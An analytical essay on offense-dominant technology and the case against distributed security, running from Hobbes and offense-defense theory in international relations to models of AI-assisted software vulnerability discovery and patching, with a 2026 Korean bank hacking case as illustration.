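# Offense-dominant technology and the dangers of distributed security

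## What offense-dominance means and how the argument runs

A technology is offense-dominant when attacking with it takes fewer resources than defending against it, and defense-dominant when the reverse is true. The terms come from the study of war. Writers on computer security, biology and artificial intelligence now use them too, because they bear on the old political question of whether people are safer when one authority holds the powerful tools or when many people do. Giving many people the means of self-defense appeals to anyone who fears tyranny, but it becomes a problem when the same means work even better for attack.

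A 2026 case shows the difficulty on a small scale. A Chinese security engineer known as Autumn published Artex, a free program that connects to AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and probes a computer network for weak points so that the owner can fix them. Autumn's page for the program restricts it to study and local testing and rules out live systems, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). In late September someone used it to attack South Korean banks anyway, and Shinhan Bank alone reported that the breach had exposed the personal data of about 25,000 customers. CrowdStrike, an American security firm, thinks the attacker may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province who wanted money, but cautions that the evidence cannot definitively identify anyone, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea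 bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026).

The damage was modest, partly because the intruder reached only supporting networks and not the banks' core systems. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026) quotes Lim Jong-in, a security professor, who advised the banks to use AI to find their own weaknesses first. This is sound advice for a bank, but following it also means more copies of this kind of tool and more people who know how to run one.

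Tools like Artex are dual-use, meaning people can use them for both protection and harm. A holder of a capability is any state, company, group or person able to use it without another's permission. Autumn posted the program for free, so anyone with a computer and access to an AI model became a holder. In distributed security, many independent holders have the means of protection, rather than a single guard. A mild example is a street where every household buys its own locks, and a more serious one is a world where every country keeps its own army.

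Armies give rise to the security dilemma, in which steps one actor takes to protect itself make others less safe. The political scientist John Herz identified the dilemma in 1950 (*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, 1997), and Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gave it the form that most later writers use. One of Jervis's examples is the British navy. Britain needed it to keep the shipping lanes open, but a navy large enough for that was bound to menace any other state with a coast, colonies or overseas trade, whatever the British intended.

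### The argument in five steps

The case against distributed security, where the technology favors attack, runs as follows.

1. Concentrated power is dangerous, so many independent actors should hold the means of protection.
2. Those means are often also means of attack.
3. Where attack is cheaper than defense, each new holder adds more threat than protection.
4. With enough holders, someone attacks, out of malice, error or fear.
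5. People then either live with continuing disaster or set up a new central guard, and with the guard the original danger returns.

Someone who fears anarchy and tyranny about equally will read this argument as a choice between two bad outcomes, while others read it as a recommendation to concentrate power. The online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* applies the later steps of the argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will control the first such systems and argues that there is no reasonable alternative to their keeping the dangerous uses from everyone else. It grants that this would leave the rest of humanity subject to the whims of two governments, but concludes that most people would probably be all right. Two readers can therefore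 agree on every step up to the last and still disagree about what to do, because they differ over how bad it would be for so few to hold that power.

### Hobbes on equality and fear

The reasoning is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live without a government, and he started from the premise that they are roughly equal. One man may be plainly stronger than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger, so strength doesn't make anyone safe.

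Hobbes then argues that people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so when two of them want something they cannot share, they become enemies. A man who plants and builds must expect others to join forces and take his crop, and perhaps his liberty or his life. Whoever drives him out then faces the same danger from someone else. Since each person has reason to distrust the rest, Hobbes thought the most reasonable protection was "anticipation", which meant mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power was great enough to be a threat.

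Step 3 rests on one passage in Hobbes. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and Hobbes held that their more modest neighbors could not survive long by defense alone. This is a claim that attack beats defense, and Hobbes offers no evidence for it. The argument depends on this claim because if a man could live safely behind a good wall, distrust would give him no reason to strike first.

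Hobbes names three reasons people fight: gain, safety and reputation. Fighting for safety corresponds to the fear in step 4, and malice loosely covers the other two. Error is a modern addition to his list, suited to tools whose accidents can spread far beyond the person who made the mistake.

He also defined war as a known readiness to fight, with no assurance to the contrary, much as foul weather is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a single shower. The harm therefore begins before any fighting does. Nobody farms, builds, sails or studies when they can't count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short."

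Hobbes addressed an obvious counterexample himself. Kings live in exactly this condition, with no common power above them, guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbors, yet their subjects go on working and the general misery does not follow. Jervis's explanation is that states are much harder to kill than people. Unlike a man asleep in a field, a country that can survive the first blow can wait to see whether its neighbor really means harm. The modern argument is in effect a prediction that this exception will end, because some weapon will become so cheap and destructive that countries are as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals.

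A commenter replying to *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* rejects the prediction but welcomes a weaker version of it, arguing that a handful of people will never be able to defeat the strongest powers but may be able to hurt them, and that this is how things should be. The commenter attributes democracy to this kind of threat, because the powerful had to take account of peasants once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. The commenter thus welcomes the same equality that frightened Hobbes. The argument works only for weapons that are strong enough to make rulers careful but too weak to wreck a society. Small arms arguably fit that description, but an engineered epidemic does not, since it would kill ordinary people as well as rulers.

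Hobbes's way out, in the next chapter, is for each person to give up the right to do anything at all to anyone, provided the others do the same. Nobody has a duty to disarm alone, since that would make him prey. People break their word easily, so promises hold only where people fear the consequences of breaking them, and the common power's job is to impose those consequences. This is the first half of step 5. Hobbes treats the guard as the solution, and in these chapters he doesn't consider that it might bring back the danger in step 1.

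### What each step rests on

Step 1 is a judgment about how people behave with unchecked power, based on historical and psychological evidence. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* compares a ruler with an obedient superintelligence to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never meets a difficulty. The child might turn out well, but that would depend on the child's whims, and according to the essay there is no strong reason to expect better of an adult. Many people share this intuition, but it is not a finding. The weaker part of step 1 is the inference marked by the word "so". The danger of one guard does not show that a thousand guards are less dangerous, and the remaining steps try to show that they are sometimes more dangerous.

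Whether protection doubles as attack, as claimed in step 2, depends on the tool. Jervis gives the clearest cases where it does not, such as barring the windows or moving to a safer neighborhood, which alarm nobody except criminals. Software that finds flaws is near the opposite extreme. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has written that the capabilities that make its models dangerous in the wrong hands also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Even writing a working attack has a legitimate use. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, notes that defenders can use such an attack to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Lee Kwang-hyung, in *AI is knocking on banks’ doors*, concludes from the Korean attacks that a blanket ban on such tools would also obstruct the researchers who use them for repairs.

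Step 3 makes two separate claims. The first, that attacking with a given technology takes fewer resources than defending against it, is empirical. The second, that each new holder therefore adds more threat than protection, follows only with a further assumption about how many holders would attack.

Suppose that stopping an attack takes *k* times the resources needed to mount it, so any *k* above 1 means offense-dominance, and that each new holder of the technology has one unit of resources. A holder who attacks forces the others to find *k* units of defense, while one who defends contributes one unit. If a share *p* of new holders attack and the rest defend, the average new holder creates a need for *pk* units of defense and supplies 1 − *p*. The need exceeds the supply only when *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1), which means more than one attacker in every eleven holders when *k* is 10, but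 only about one in a thousand when *k* is 1,000.

So a slight advantage for attack does little harm among mostly decent people, which step 3 in its usual form overlooks. The harm becomes serious when the advantage is enormous, as people fear it will be with epidemics and with weapons that nobody has invented yet. The calculation also favors distributed security in one respect, because it lets each holder's defense protect everybody. If holders guard only themselves, an attacker can pick out whoever spent least on defense. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes the similar point that attackers can put all their effort into whatever the defenders have neglected, while defenders have to prepare for everything.

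Whether software favors offense or defense is disputed. Once a defender finds a flaw and issues a patch to remove it, attackers lose that flaw for good. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* concludes that flaw-finding AI helps defense even more than attack. A November 2026 Times Leader editorial, *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, likewise says defenders have at least a temporary advantage. Both judgments depend on people installing the patches, because a patch protects only those who install it.

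Step 4 is logically stronger. If every holder has some chance of attacking, and that chance does not shrink as holders multiply, then with enough holders an attack becomes nearly certain. The open questions are how many holders there will be and how likely each is to attack. The number of holders can grow without anyone deciding that it should. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find, in six hours, a real flaw in a program running on more than 40,000 websites. Otto reported the flaw, but adds that thousands of other people are presumably learning that they can do the same, and that some of them mean harm.

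The part of step 4 that concerns fear has been studied at length, but the historical evidence for it is weaker than that attention suggests. The usual reasoning is that when offense has the advantage, ambitious states expect their attacks to succeed, and contented states have more cause to strike before a neighbor does. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, sets out that reasoning and asks whether worse outcomes must follow. The political scientist James Fearon examined the historical record in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, first presented in 1995, and called the support "decidedly mixed". Two facts support the theory: the great powers have kept the peace with one another since nuclear weapons arrived, and states that share a border have fought far more often than states at a distance. But the frequency of war across broad historical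 periods does not follow the pattern that the theory predicts. Fear among armed equals is therefore a real mechanism, but it does not reliably predict war.

Step 5 assumes that only two outcomes are possible, a free-for-all or a single guard. Its supporters have a reason for thinking that the old alternatives will not return. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) argues that past balances of power lasted because rulers depended on the people they governed and because would-be oppressors had little information and limited reach. Broad access to AI that can invent new weapons and build better AI would not rest on either condition, and the essay's author doubts that it could stay stable. This is a forecast about institutions, and anyone who designs a workable arrangement between the two outcomes would refute step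 5 but not the other four steps.

The argument also fails outright for any technology where step 2 or step 3 is false. Step 2 is false for window bars, since nobody can attack with them. Step 3 is false for cryptography, which even *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* calls the classic case of a defense that people can distribute widely. Whether to distribute single-purpose tools therefore has to be settled one technology at a time, and for many of them the answer will favor distribution.

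General-purpose AI is harder to sort in this way, because distributing it gives people access to everything it can help them make. The same author argues that a single cheap technology of mass destruction with no adequate defense would defeat the whole plan, no matter how many other technologies favor the defender. If that is right, those who want to distribute advanced AI must either show that it can't help people make such a technology or find a way to distribute it without giving them that ability.

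## How security studies defines and measures the balance

In the previous section, *k* stood for the resources needed to stop an attack divided by those needed to mount it. Such a ratio is hard to measure. Political scientists have argued for almost fifty years over what it should include, how to measure it, and whether it explains why wars happen. Their debate is about armies and territory, and most of it goes back to Jervis's 1978 article.

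### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The other is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell if a state's equipment or conduct is defensive or offensive.

He divided advantage into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. The second is whether a state, with the forces it already has, would do better to strike or to wait.

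Whether an arms race slows or escalates depends on how much a state must spend to offset each dollar of its rival's arms. Suppose it takes fifty cents. If one state adds $100 million of arms, its neighbor can restore its safety with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the race dies out. If it takes two dollars, the responses grow to $200 million, $400 million and $800 million, until one state runs out of money or decides to fight.

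How a crisis unfolds depends on whether states choose to strike or wait. In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilization, so each had a reason to hurry. Their navies felt no such pressure, because submarines, mines and coastal forts protected ships in port.

Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
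|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis even contented states are tempted to strike first. Europe before 1914 comes closest. | States alarm one another somewhat, but modest replies restore their safety. Most of history looks like this. |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get warning of attack, but conquest remains possible. Jervis's example is hypothetical: rivals who rely on missile submarines that have become easy to hunt. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. Europe could have had this after 1900 if its leaders had understood their own weapons. |

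When defense has the advantage, a state that arms still frightens its neighbors, but less. If outsiders can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, the state can avoid frightening them at all by buying only defensive arms. Peaceful states can then recognize one another, and governments that want an arms treaty can specify which weapons to ban. But if attack is cheap enough, even a peaceful state may be unable to afford protection by defensive arms alone and will buy offensive ones, a limit that matters for the argument about distributed security.

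Delegates to the disarmament talks between the world wars already disagreed about whether offensive weapons could be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon's character depended on "which end of it you are looking at." Jervis thought this too pessimistic. He conceded that hardly any weapon is useful only for attack, but argued that some are useful almost only for defense, and that most of these are immobile, such as forts and fixed guns. Russia's broad railroad gauge is another example, since it hindered any invader's trains and would also have hindered Russia's own if it had invaded another country.

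### From easy conquest to war

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) describes ten ways that easy conquest leads to war. Several work through temptation and fear. Even moderate governments expand when it is easy to do so. A state with weak borders wants wider ones, and it fiercely resists its neighbors' gains because a rival can use small gains to win more.

The offense-defense balance also affects when states choose to attack. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a state's two-to-one disadvantage in forces into a two-to-one advantage. If attackers need three times the defender's strength to conquer, the surprise gains the state very little, but if they need only one and a half times, it makes conquest possible. When a smaller advantage is enough to conquer, slow changes in relative strength also become more dangerous, because a state that expects to fall behind has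 more reason to fight while it can still win.

Offense dominance also harms diplomacy. Governments more often act without warning and leave others to accept the result or fight. They sign fewer agreements, because cheating brings larger gains and small violations matter more. They also keep more secrets, so rivals misjudge each other's strength. Arms races speed up. Offense dominance also reinforces itself, as states buy more offensive forces and feel obliged to back even reckless allies whom they can't risk losing.

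Van Evera mentions one effect in the other direction, that states rally more quickly to the victim of an attack when they know they could be next, but he thinks the other effects outweigh it. Fearon raised a more basic objection: easy conquest should make governments careful, since a war then carries a greater risk of total defeat. Van Evera accepts the logic but replies that very few leaders in history have reasoned that way. His reply is fair about the past, but it applies less to weapons whose effects their users have not yet had time to learn.

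### The balance as a cost ratio

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998) defines the balance more exactly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A high ratio favors defense, so this ratio is the inverse of *k*.

To make the ratio meaningful, they assume that both sides use their forces as well as possible, so that a badly led army doesn't count as evidence about weapons. They also calculate the ratio for a particular geography and force size. Size matters because an army large enough to cover a whole frontier leaves no flank for the attacker to go around. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have argued more generally that the balance can shift as both sides invest more.

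Suppose a country spends $10 billion on the forces that guard a province behind a mountain range, and its neighbor would need forces costing $30 billion to take it. The ratio is 3, which makes *k* one-third. If the same province were on an open plain, the neighbor might need only $15 billion, a ratio of 1.5. Attack would then cost half as much as before, but still more than defense. The situation would be offense-dominant in this report's sense only if some new weapon brought the attacker's cost below $10 billion.

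Many security scholars use "offense-dominant" more loosely. Van Evera thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he calls a period offense-dominant when conquest is easier than usual. The open plain might qualify under his definition.

The ratio also does not predict who would win. A neighbor with $40 billion to spend can take the province even across the mountains. Glaser and Kaufmann therefore treat a state's total resources separately, though critics have complained that they do not fully exclude power and skill from the balance.

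*Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001) describes a hypothetical way for the military to measure the balance. Each year the US Army would stage a mock battle at its training center in California. The defending commander would get a fixed budget to buy any conventional weapons at current prices. The attacking commander's budget would increase until the attack succeeded in, say, 90 percent of trials. Lynn-Jones compares the result to official figures for inflation or fuel economy, which are somewhat arbitrary but good enough to show a trend. However, nobody could run the exercise for past centuries, and it would not show what leaders at the time believed.

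A weapon's effect on the offense-defense balance depends on how and where it is used. Even anti-aircraft missiles, which seem defensive because they can only hit planes that come within range, can support an attack. Jervis points out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they covered its advancing troops. Distance and bases can matter as much as the equipment. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. The Japanese fleet was then strong enough to fight near home but too weak to win far away, while American ships would have had to cross an ocean without protected bases.

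The ratio also depends on the attacker's goal. A force that could never occupy a country might still blockade it or burn its capital, so the ratio between the same two opponents can be very different for conquest and for punishment.

### What the critics found

*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) tests the narrowest version of the theory, in which technology alone sets the balance. It examines two innovations that add mobility, which should help attackers (railroads and the tank), and two that add firepower, which should help defenders (the improved rifles and artillery of the nineteenth century, and nuclear weapons). Lieber concluded that technology occasionally favors one side, but that leaders' beliefs about the technological balance had little effect on the likelihood of war.

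He later expanded the study into a book. According to Damon Coletta's review, *War and the Engineers*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book repeatedly finds that states could use mobility to defend as well as attack, and that attackers could find ways around firepower. For example, soldiers took cover from shells, and nuclear-armed governments turned to brinkmanship. The railroad is a particularly good case for him because Van Evera agrees about the facts. In the First World War, trains helped defenders rush troops to a threatened point, while invaders found the tracks torn up or built to the wrong gauge.

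The usual defense of the theory is that Lieber tested equipment but left out doctrine, meaning how armies plan to use their equipment. He did so because equipment is easier to measure, and because he assumed that powerful militaries soon find the best use for what they have. Coletta doubts this assumption, since the German army spent years between the wars reorganizing and experimenting before its tanks broke through in 1940. France had tanks too, and Jervis cites the view that a concentrated reserve of them could have cut off the German advance. Defending the theory this way saves its broader form, but it means accepting that one can tell little about who has the advantage from a list of weapons.

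Stephen Biddle, another critic, goes further and argues that the balance depends mostly on how armies fight. In March 1918, with hardly any tanks, German infantry broke through a front that had barely moved in three years. Lynn-Jones writes that Biddle, Fearon and Lieber each tested versions of the theory, against the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars, and concluded that it failed.

Van Evera's broader definition includes geography, the popularity of governments and the strength of alliances along with weapons and doctrine. Critics object that nobody can measure such a mixture, and that it makes the theory's main prediction nearly true by definition. If "easy conquest" partly means that no ally will help the victim, it is unsurprising that wars are more common when conquest is easy. Lynn-Jones, who defends the theory, suggests replacing the single balance with several, each suited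 to different questions.

Both camps' favorite evidence is the outbreak of war in 1914. Machine guns, trenches, barbed wire and railroads gave defenders an enormous advantage, yet the European powers all adopted offensive plans. The French general Joseph Joffre asked for a larger standing army in 1913 because he expected the war to be decided before reservists could arrive. A critic can say that war came even though the real balance should have led to peace. Van Evera replies that leaders act on the balance they believe in, so a false belief that attackers have the advantage is as dangerous as a true one. But he admits that the causes of such false beliefs are obscure, and a theory that depends on them is hard to use for prediction.

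German leaders may also not have fully believed that attack had the advantage. Jervis noted that Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared what the war would bring, and Lieber, in *War and the Engineers*, used newer histories based on newly available archives to challenge common beliefs about the war. If German leaders had doubts, a mistaken faith in attack explains less of their decision.

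Believing that defense has the advantage can also be dangerous. In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated how effective attack had become. This made them slower to panic, but it also made German expansion look less alarming, so they did too little to stop it while they could.

### Has the balance changed much?

Some scholars think the balance has varied too little to explain much. Ted Hopf compared European wars in 1495–1521 with those in 1521–1559. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, the number of great powers changed between the two periods but wars remained about as frequent, and Hopf considered a steady offense-defense balance the better explanation. A broader version of the argument is that defense always has the advantage.

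Hopf's comparison covers only two periods, and a steady rate of war is poor evidence of a steady balance because states adjust. If attack gets cheaper, they may build more forts or find more allies and fight about as often as before, but at greater expense.

Van Evera tried to score the balance directly for the great powers since the 1700s. The table below gives four of his seven columns. The other three separately rate diplomacy, leaders' beliefs about military factors, and leaders' beliefs about diplomacy.

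| Period | Military factors favored | Military and diplomatic factors together favored | Leaders believed the two together favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither clearly | Neither clearly | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–1856 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1856–1871 | Neither clearly | Attack | Attack | Medium |
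| 1871–1890 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–1945 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

War tracks belief almost perfectly, which at first sight strongly supports the theory. But the evidence that beliefs matter more than reality comes entirely from the First World War, because the columns for belief and reality differ in only one row, 1890–1918. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* criticizes the use of this same war as both the main source of the theory's hypotheses and their main test. The ratings are the author's own estimates, made with full knowledge of which periods were violent, and there are only eight of them.

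The military column of Van Evera's table changes six times in about two centuries. Diplomacy also shifts the balance, as in the 1860s, when Prussia's opportunity came mostly from Britain and Russia losing interest in stopping other states' expansion. Yet Van Evera also says that conquest was never easy in an absolute sense during these years, so the two camps on whether the balance moves disagree less than they seem to. The ratio may well have swung between, say, 3 and 1.5 without ever falling below 1.

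In ancient China, mass infantry replaced chariots, siege engines improved, and the number of independent states fell from about two hundred in the eighth century BCE to seven by the late fifth and one by the late third. Van Evera treats this decline as a clear measure of the growing power of attack, but the number would also have fallen at a constant cost ratio if a few rich states had conquered many poor ones.

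### Why the middle may be worst

Most researchers in this field study how often wars happen. Trager, with Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, instead studied how well off states are, which also depends on how much they spend on weapons they never use. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. States are best off when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small force is enough to deter it. As the advantage shifts toward attack, their welfare falls, then partly recovers as attack's advantage becomes large.

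The fall is familiar, since keeping the peace takes more arms as attack gets cheaper. The recovery is more surprising, but a simple textbook contest shows one way it could happen. Two states compete for a province worth 100 to each. The attacker spends *a*, the defender spends *d*, and the attacker wins with probability *ma*/(*ma* + *d*), where *m* is the attacker's advantage. Each side's best choice is to spend 100*m*/(1 + *m*)².

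If *m* is 1, each spends 25, and together they spend half the value of the prize. If *m* is 9, each spends only 9, and the attacker wins nine times in ten. Spending is the same if *m* is one-ninth, but the defender wins nine times in ten. The rivals waste most when they are evenly matched, because a little extra spending is then most likely to decide the result. The calculation leaves out the damage of war, which makes a large advantage for attack worse than a large advantage for defense.

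### From taking land to doing damage

The cost ratio can describe attackers other than armies. For example, it can compare the resources needed to start an epidemic with those needed to prevent one. But in war, much of what has kept the ratio above 1 is the difficulty of conquest. An invader has to cross defended ground, feed troops at the end of a lengthening supply line and then control a hostile population. Someone who only wants to destroy doesn't have to occupy territory, and often doesn't have to cross defended ground either. The long record of defense requiring fewer resources than conquest is therefore weak evidence that defense requires fewer resources than destruction.

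Easy conquest can lead to war in several ways, which don't all apply equally when the attacker captures nothing. Territorial motives, such as expanding to get safer borders, mostly disappear. Secrecy and distrust of agreements remain, and may well get worse, since a laboratory is easier to hide than an armored division. Jervis's test for defensive equipment applies least well, because he looked for things that could not travel, and a computer program can be sent anywhere in seconds.

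The hopeful end of the U-shaped curve is also in doubt. In the contest over the province, the winner still has the province afterward. But if the attacker values destroying it as much as its owner values keeping it, an advantage of 9 means that the province is destroyed nine times in ten. Lower spending on arms does little to make up for that loss.

Whether nuclear weapons favor offense or defense depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Jervis thought no defense against them was possible, but he judged that they worked much like a defensive advantage, because any attacker would be destroyed in return. Van Evera likewise scores the years after 1945 as favoring defense. Both had in mind governments that wanted to gain something and survive. For an attacker who cares about neither gain nor survival, nuclear weapons are among the most offense-dominant weapons ever built.

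## What happens when attackers and defenders both invest more

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that *k*, the cost of stopping an attack divided by the cost of mounting it, probably changes for invasions and for software as both sides spend more. Growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Some earlier definitions assumed that *k* stays the same. Under that assumption, if $3 million of attacking forces can just overcome $1 million of defenses, then $6 million can just overcome $2 million, and the balance between two neighbors does not change when both double their armies.

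Better tools act like extra investment, so the question matters beyond military budgets. A program that doubles the number of flaws people find in an hour has much the same effect as doubling every attacker's and defender's staff.

### Covering a front

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates its troops in one place. The defender has the advantage in any single fight, so the attacker needs superior numbers to break through (the traditional rule of thumb is three to one). But only so many troops can fight effectively in one place.

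Suppose the front has ten places to attack, a breakthrough takes two-to-one superiority, and one unit is the largest force that fits in one place. If each side has one unit, the defender can put a tenth of a unit at each place. The attacker sends its whole army to one place, loses 0.2 units, and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, the number falls back to 0.8. With five, the defender has half a unit at every place, which is just enough to stop a full unit, so nobody gets through. A larger attacking army wouldn't help at that point, since the extra troops would have nowhere to fight.

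The Normandy landings of 1944 fit the early part of this pattern. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, then struck a few of them in great strength. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that much larger armies on both sides would have let the Germans defend every plausible site. They suggest something similar about 1940. France had fortified only part of its border, partly because of the cost, and Germany went around the fortifications. This example is less convincing, since France also made poor use of the tanks it already had. A model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues provides better support. It has several dozen parameters and produces the same rise and fall.

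### Finding every flaw

The software model concerns zero days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Both sides search the same program at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. If the program has ten flaws and the defender finds *D* of them, an attacker who finds *A* can expect *A*(10 − *D*)/10 of them to be zero days.

An attacker who wants to find one working flaw on average must therefore spend 10/(10 − *D*), which makes *k* equal to *D*(10 − *D*)/10. *k* is 0.9 when the defender spends 1, 2.5 when the defender spends 5, and 0.9 again when the defender spends 9. Beyond 9, no amount of searching gives the attacker an average of one working flaw. As the defender spends more, the program goes from defense-dominant to offense-dominant and back, although the only thing that changes is how much people use the technology.

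Invasions and software share four features that together are enough to produce this pattern. A point that the defender covers fully is safe. A defender with enough money can cover every point. If the defender has less, the attacker can find points that are thinly covered. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

A toy calculation illustrates how late the defender's gains can come. A program has 20 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*, independently of the attacker. The attacker can use a given flaw with probability *a*(1 − *d*), so it has at least one usable flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^20. The table assumes that both sides search equally well. Its last column also assumes that each fix has only a 90 percent chance of reaching the computer under attack.

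| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker's chance if every fix is installed | Attacker's chance if 90% of fixes are installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 88% |

If attacker and defender are equally skilled, the defender is no safer when both find nine in ten flaws than when both find one in ten. Nearly all the benefit of searching comes from finding the last few flaws, and most of it disappears if some fixes are never installed. With 90 percent of fixes installed, the attacker still succeeds 88 percent of the time even when both sides have found every flaw. Installing more fixes can therefore matter more than finding more flaws. When both sides find 99 percent of flaws, raising the share of fixes installed from 90 to 99 percent would cut the attacker's chance of success from 90 percent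 to about 33 percent.

The risk also depends on how the missing fixes are spread across computers. If nine computers in ten install every fix and the tenth installs none, the average chance of a break-in at 99 percent discovery is only about 26 percent, but the tenth computer is almost certain to be broken into.

A more detailed model in CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* supports the emphasis on deployment. It estimates that if people could write both attacks and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than today, because attackers would no longer need time to prepare but users would still take time to install the patches. By contrast, installing patches five times faster would reduce the peak number of exposed flaws by about a quarter.

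Both the toy calculation and Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model assume that the two sides search independently. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching achieves little. This fairly describes the low end of the curve, where each side finds a small random sample of the flaws. However, if everyone uses similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws, which would favor the defender. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, the attacker would get nothing at any level of investment.

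### Where the pattern breaks

Defenders can find and fix every flaw only if the number of flaws is limited. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* suggests that this may be realistic for a well-maintained program. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that its developers had found with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders can "finally find them all," according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. But the number of flaws found doesn't show how many remain. A second, independent search that found almost nothing new would be better evidence that few are left.

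Most software also keeps changing. Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, suppliers' updates and even repairs can introduce flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose supply of hidden flaws refills in this way. If AI reports problems faster than the staff can check and repair them, a backlog forms and the staff get worse at deciding what to fix first, so faster discovery alone is not enough.

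*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) shows that under such conditions, equal improvement on both sides can leave the defender much worse off. In its model, the defender must discover each new flaw and then patch it, while attackers who know about the flaw attract others. In one example, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, the defender discovers flaws at 0.25, and patching runs at 0.20 after allowing for new arrivals. Attackers then exploit each flaw 34 times on average before it is patched. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20, but also raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55. Because attackers now multiply faster than the defender discovers flaws, the few flaws that stay hidden for long attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

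The average is infinite only if attackers can multiply without limit. In another version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades, the average stays finite. The result also depends on which rates double. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers attract one another, but not the rate at which each attacker finishes and leaves. If that doubles too, their formula gives about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than before. If new flaws also arrive twice as fast, the whole system runs at double speed and the average returns to 34. The example therefore doesn't show that AI will favor attackers, but it does show that speeding up either patching or discovery helps little when the other is slower.

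Some targets can't be fixed, such as an old device whose manufacturer has closed. If one of the 20 flaws in the toy calculation is permanent, an attacker who finds 99 percent of flaws succeeds about 99 percent of the time, however good the defender is. Every improvement in searching then helps the attacker, and the curve has no later half in which improvements favor the defender.

Other defenders could fix their systems but don't, so the case where both sides invest equally doesn't apply to them. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organizations, meaning companies that have old software and few security staff and are often slow to install updates. In a British government survey, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone suggest that this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble when each attack took skilled labor and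 criminals only had time to attack some of the vulnerable companies. Customers also bear part of the harm from a breach, which weakens a company's incentive to prevent it. If AI makes attacks cheap, the gamble fails, and these companies may learn this only after serious losses.

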